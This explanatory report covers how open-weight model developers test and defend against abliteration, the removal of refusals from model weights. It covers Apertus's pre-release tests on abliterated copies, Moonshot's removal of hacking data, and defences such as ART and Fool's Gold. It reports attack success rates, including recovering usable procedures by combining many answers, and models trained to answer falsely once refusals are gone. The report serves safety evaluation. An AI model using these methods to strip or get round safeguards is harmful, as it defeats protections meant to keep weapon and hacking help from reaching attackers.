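Apertus is a family of open models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Before releasing the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Apertus 1.5 in October 2026, the developers themselves abliterated the release candidates. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) says they wanted to confirm that the models lacked dangerous capabilities, whether or not they refused requests.

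They used these copies to test whether the models could help with weapons, military and other dual-use knowledge, disinformation, and sexual abuse. People tested them by hand in five languages, and the safety lead then recommended whether to release the models. The team also gave early access to outside evaluators, including Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's centre for nuclear, biological and chemical protection.

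The abliterated copies produced weapon recipes that looked realistic, but none that the team examined had enough information for someone to build the weapon at home or went beyond what was on the web. The result would have looked alarming if the team had checked only whether the copies answered. On sexual abuse, the team tested marginal risk using other derivatives as the baseline, and found that an abliterated Apertus complied no better than abliterated models of the same size that anyone could already download.

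Xu and colleagues assume that people who make derivatives will remove the refusals without teaching the model anything new. That is true of most abliterated models on Hugging Face, and it makes the test cheap enough for a university to run. But the test wouldn't detect what a well-funded attacker could add by training, which OpenAI tried to measure.

The tests had other limits. The team left biological weapons out of the weapons scenario because an attacker at home would lack the equipment, and they considered such tests more important for frontier models. They list no abliterated copies for hacking, although the security company Orange Cyberdefense found Apertus much less useful for attacks than other common open models. In describing the manual tests, the team gives no refusal rates or ability scores for the abliterated copies. Abliteration sometimes damages a model, so a more careful edit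 might have produced better answers.

Apertus was also an easy case because it is a less capable model. Its 70-billion-parameter version scored 56.9% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, while Young measured about 85% for abliterated copies of Gemma-4-31B. The two teams ran the test differently, but the gap is large enough that the reassuring results for Apertus don't carry over to Gemma 4. The procedure would still apply, and Google could publish the results of a similar one for its next release.

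### Removing the skill instead

Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed hacking-related material both from the training text and from the environments in which the model practised, while trying to keep its general coding skill. It then measured the effect on an in-house test of finding and exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

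| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot's cuts doubled the share of hacking tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model was still far better at hacking than Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, and kept about five-sixths of the improvement over it.

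Moonshot said it aimed not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with its open releases. This is a marginal standard, because the frontier depends on what other developers have done. The cuts took Kimi K3.1 Pro from almost five points above DeepSeek's open model to almost five points below it. A 48-point jump over Kimi K3 was acceptable under this standard because a competitor had already gone further. If DeepSeek publishes a better model, Moonshot can publish one too under the same standard.

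The approach has an advantage over refusal training because abliteration can't restore a skill the model never learned. Moonshot is in effect assuming that people will remove the refusals but that most won't be able to replace the missing training. That assumption seems right for hobbyists, but the large gains from GLM-5.3's extra training suggest it is less safe for a company with its own security data.

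Filtering worked less well for OpenAI, which halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss and saw no noticeable difference in its biology scores. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare this with studies in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, and suggest that the details of the filter matter. They conclude from the studies so far that removing a whole field of science or engineering gives more durable protection than removing a niche topic or examples of bad behaviour.

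They leave open whether filtering can work when a dangerous ability is closely tied to a useful one, as with attacking and defending computers. Moonshot's result partly answers this. A model that is very good at programming evidently has much of what it needs to exploit software, even without the hacking material, so a developer that wanted a much larger reduction might have to accept a model that is worse at programming.

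### Defences built into the weights

Researchers have also tried to make refusals harder to remove, or to make removing them less useful. Casper and colleagues argue that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make undoing them too much work to be worthwhile.

Several defences have done poorly against attackers who adapt to them. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reviews one called ART, which trains a model to keep refusing under simulated abliteration. In its creators' own tests, variants of abliteration still succeeded 49 to 68% of the time. Another defence plants a false signal to mislead anyone looking for the refusal direction, but attacks that accounted for it succeeded 65% of the time.

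Russinovich, of Microsoft, assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing the refusals. Fool's Gold trains a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions once that has happened. The answers are fluent and look complete but get something essential wrong. Before the refusals are removed, the model is supposed to behave normally.

An experiment on Qwen3-14B helps explain how this can work. Russinovich trained the model to write a meaningless marker in reply to certain prompts while simulating abliteration. The model wrote the marker in 0.55% of its replies before real abliteration and 99.98% afterwards. Without the simulation, the trained model wrote the marker 78% of the time before abliteration and almost never afterwards. A developer can therefore train a model to show a behaviour almost only after abliteration, and Fool's Gold does this with false answers instead of a marker.

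Russinovich tried the defence on eight models, including gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-31B, and seven met criteria set in advance. With their refusals removed, an automatic judge found a fatal error in 51 to 90% of their answers about chemical and biological hazards, which was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for abliterated copies without the defence. In the weakest case, the judge found no fatal error in about half of the answers. Russinovich aims only to make the model too unreliable to trust, so some answers can still be right.

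The remaining correct answers are a problem if an attacker can pick them out. By combining many answers to the same question, Russinovich recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the test requests on Qwen3-14B, and considerably more on some other models. A perfect way to check each answer would have raised the Qwen3-14B figure to 41.7%. The defence therefore works best against people who know too little to notice mistakes, and a ready-made derivative also helps these people most.

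It does nothing against prompts that trick the original model into answering, and it isn't claimed to stop an attacker who already has correct information to train on. A false procedure could also be dangerous, and Russinovich says safe use would require closer supervision of the false answers. Honest users would be worse off too, since a toxicologist who downloaded an abliterated copy to avoid needless refusals might get a confident but wrong reply.

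Fool's Gold also fails if an attacker can get the model without the defence. OpenAI and Google have already published the undefended weights of gpt-oss and Gemma 4, so neither company can protect those models this way. Russinovich used these models as stand-ins for unreleased ones.
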